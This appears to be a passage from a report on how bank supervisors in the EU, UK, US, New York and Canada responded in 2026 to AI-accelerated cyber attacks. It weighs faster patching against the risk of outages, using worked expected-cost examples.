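Supervisors mostly responded to faster attacks by pressing firms to carry out existing duties faster. Crisanto and colleagues compared the responses of authorities in 11 jurisdictions and found that they were reinforcing existing frameworks instead of writing special rules for AI. Their comparison lists no patching deadline in days. The authorities commented on the paper, and this may have led it to understate some differences, but the official texts support its main finding.

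| Date in 2026 | Text | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May | UK joint statement on frontier AI | Reinforces existing rules and adds no new expectations |
| 25 June, published 7 July | Warning from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) | Doesn't bind banks |
| 7 July | ECB letter to bank chief executives | A supervisor's expectation, resting on binding rules in DORA |
| During the year | New York guidance on a heightened threat | Guidance alongside the binding Part 500 |
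| During the year | Two Canadian bulletins on AI and technology risk | Considerations for firms, not new rules |
| 19 November | UK draft guidance on cyber resilience | Would clarify existing rules; consultation closes on 26 February 2027 |
| 19 November | UK practices on AI and cyber risk | Non-binding and outside the consultation |

*Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter from the chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, puts the most pressure on banks. It gives the banks that the ECB supervises directly until 31 October to submit an action plan with resources, responsibilities and timelines. Its short-term priorities include faster patching "at scale", starting with internet-facing systems. Banks are also to check that they have enough staff and "change capacity", resolve open findings from earlier inspections, and cover emergency fixes in their supplier contracts.

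The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), called the letter a material escalation of supervisory expectations. A letter is weaker than a formal decision, but a bank can't safely ignore it, because the team that receives the plan also inspects the bank, and the ECB can order a bank to correct its weaknesses. Each team is to discuss the plan with its bank and monitor progress. The ECB also intends to compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks, though Buch gave no date. Germany's BaFin has meanwhile created a division for short, targeted IT inspections, according to Crisanto and colleagues, so German banks may soon have to show that their procedures work in practice.

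The ESRB, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published its warning on the same day as the letter. It called for a coordinated response from AI providers, software makers, open-source maintainers, banks and authorities, since no bank can solve the problem alone. According to Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences*, the ESRB warned that response times have shortened from days to minutes. Like the similar claim by Crisanto and colleagues, this does not show how quickly a bank must install patches.

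A common European deadline is possible, but regulators have not promised one. Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a law-firm blog, reports that the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets are working with national supervisors to clarify what they expect. The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) cites their mandate to bring national supervisors' approaches closer together.

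British authorities have relied on explaining what they expect of firms. In the May statement, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury told firms to use automation to fix vulnerabilities where appropriate, and to consider replacing systems that vendors no longer support. The November package goes into more detail. Shepherd (2026) reports in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* that the draft guidance is aimed mainly at banks, building societies and insurers, but that payment and electronic money firms should read it too.

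The practices on AI published alongside it are more specific about patching. According to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026), the regulators want firms to replace periodic searches for flaws with continuous monitoring, starting with external-facing systems. They encourage automatic patching where feasible, particularly hot patching. They caution that advanced AI can give different results when it assesses the same system twice, so staff need to check its findings.

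Firms seem to have understood the regulators' message before the practices were published. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 64% of respondents said that patching and vulnerability management had seen the greatest increase in management attention because of frontier AI. The survey did not measure results, and respondents may have given the answer they knew their regulators wanted.

New York and Canada took a similar approach. Crisanto and colleagues summarise New York's guidance as measures for a "heightened cyber security threat environment", which includes the release of AI models that materially change the risk. The measures cover reducing the ways attackers can get in, detecting threats, and recovering from attacks. Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, wants boards to receive timely information on how faster threats affect a firm's ability to prevent, detect and recover from attacks.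 In its guideline on technology risk, OSFI already expects banks to apply patches in a controlled and timely way, but it does not define either word.

### Where US federal bank regulators stand

US federal bank regulators have no patching deadline comparable to CISA's. Their long-standing security guidelines require each bank to have an information security programme suited to its risks and to ensure that changes to systems holding customer data fit that programme. In the comparison by Crisanto and colleagues, the Federal Reserve's 2026 response consists of a speech and congressional testimony by Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision. Bowman called for regular communication with banks of all sizes and a review of regulatory approaches in light of industry feedback. The Fed also emphasised that banks should have flexibility in how they adopt AI.

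CISA's directive may still influence banks. It doesn't apply directly to government contractors, but agencies must review the contracts of those that run or support their systems, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, gave providers until 7 December to adopt matching rules. Banks buy services from some of the same companies, so they could get faster fixes without a rule of their own. CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, has also strongly encouraged all of the agency's partners to do something similar, according to Inside Privacy. A bank breached through a flaw it left open for two months can expect to be asked why it didn't follow that advice.

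A US executive order set up a clearing house called Gold Eagle to coordinate the discovery, confirmation and patching of flaws across critical infrastructure. The order also widens access to government security tools for eligible operators, including banks. It relies on cooperation with industry, so banks still decide when to install each fix.

US regulators treat bad changes as seriously as some attacks. Since 2022, a federal rule has required banks to notify their regulator within 36 hours of a serious computer incident. The regulators' examples include ransomware and a failed system upgrade that causes widespread outages for customers. A bank whose rushed patch takes its app offline for a day may therefore have to make the same report as a bank that has been attacked.

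### When every bank installs the same update

Faster patching could also make banks more likely to have outages at the same time. In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described cyber and operational risks as an increasingly prominent threat to financial stability, with common technologies and providers linking firms more closely. The bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole system, noted that shared dependencies can intensify disruption. A faulty update to a widely used product could cause such disruption without an attacker, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024.

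Short deadlines increase this risk because they start on the same day for everyone. If 100 banks spread an installation evenly over 30 days, about three install it each day. If they have three days, about 33 install it each day, and a fault that takes two days to appear reaches most of them before anyone can warn the others. Customers can usually cope with one bank's outage by using another card or bank, but not if a large part of the system fails at once, when payments between banks may also back up.

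November's outages at three large US banks could be an early example, but banks separately rushing through different patches could also fail in the same week.

Banks could install a patch in sequence, a few hours apart. If they all delayed it instead, nobody would find a fault in it. Suppose ten banks are ready to install the same patch on the same morning, and there is a 1% chance of a fault that costs each affected bank $20 million and shows up within two hours. If all ten install together, the expected outage loss is 10 × $20 million × 1%, or $2 million. If they install two hours apart, a fault affects only the first bank and the expected loss is $200,000.

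The sequence also leaves nine of the banks exposed for longer. The last one starts 18 hours after the first, and the waits add up to 90 hours, or 3.75 days. Using the earlier figures of a 0.002 daily chance of a $100 million breach for an exposed system, the waits add an expected cost of $750,000. That brings the total to $950,000, less than half of $2 million. The sequence costs more than it saves if the chance of a fault is below about 0.4%. The calculation leaves out the extra harm when ten banks fail together, and each bank's own staged rollout, which would reduce the losses with or without the sequence.

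The arrangement needs banks to take turns going first and to report problems within minutes. It could be part of the coordinated patching that CMORG advises. A regulator that sets a three-day deadline would need to leave time for this sequence, which the ten banks in the example would finish in under a day.

### How much extra outage risk is acceptable?

Supervisors want banks to patch faster and keep services stable, but they mention the conflict between these aims only briefly. In the UK joint statement, firms are to fix vulnerabilities faster "while mitigating the operational risks from doing so". Buch's letter calls for rapid fixes "while maintaining operational stability". Neither these documents nor the binding rules above give a figure for the extra outage risk a bank may accept in return for speed.

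UK operational resilience rules require banks to set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the longest disruption they consider tolerable. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. Suppose a bank sets a tolerance of 12 hours for card payments. If it has practised undoing a patch and can do so in an hour, it would stay well within the tolerance after a bad patch but exceed it after a ransomware attack that takes a week to clean up. The rules therefore favour fast patching with a reliable rollback.

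An impact tolerance limits how long each disruption lasts but not how often disruptions happen. A bank with a 12-hour tolerance could have 20 one-hour outages in a year without breaching it. Its customers and supervisors would object long before the twentieth, so the bank can't use the tolerance alone to decide how much extra risk to take.

DORA also requires firms to set a tolerance for IT risk and to analyse how much disruption they can bear, but again sets no common figure. Buch went further and told banks to review their thresholds, including those "related to increased patch management frequency", which acknowledged that patching more often may require different limits but left each bank to choose them. CMORG's voluntary advice is that a board's risk appetite should support rapid repairs, but it does not set limits either.

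The expected-cost formula shows what a figure might look like. Patching a day earlier avoids an expected breach loss of A·λ. Since a bad change costs F, the bank can accept an additional chance of an outage of up to:

A·λ / F

With the earlier figures of $100 million for a breach and $20 million for a bad change, the bank should test for one more day if doing so would lower the chance of an outage by more than one percentage point on an exposed system (λ = 0.002) or a tenth of a point on an internal one (λ = 0.0002).

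Regulators have reasons not to publish such a number. The right value differs between banks and systems, the inputs are rough, and a published figure could look like permission for outages. But when nobody sets one, the decision falls to the manager on duty, who may expect more trouble from an outage today than from a breach that might never happen.

A board can set its own figure and show it to the supervisor before an emergency. The supervisor may still object if a patch then brings down the payments system, but a bank that recorded why it limited its tests is in a much better position than TSB, which didn't document its decision to drop a test.
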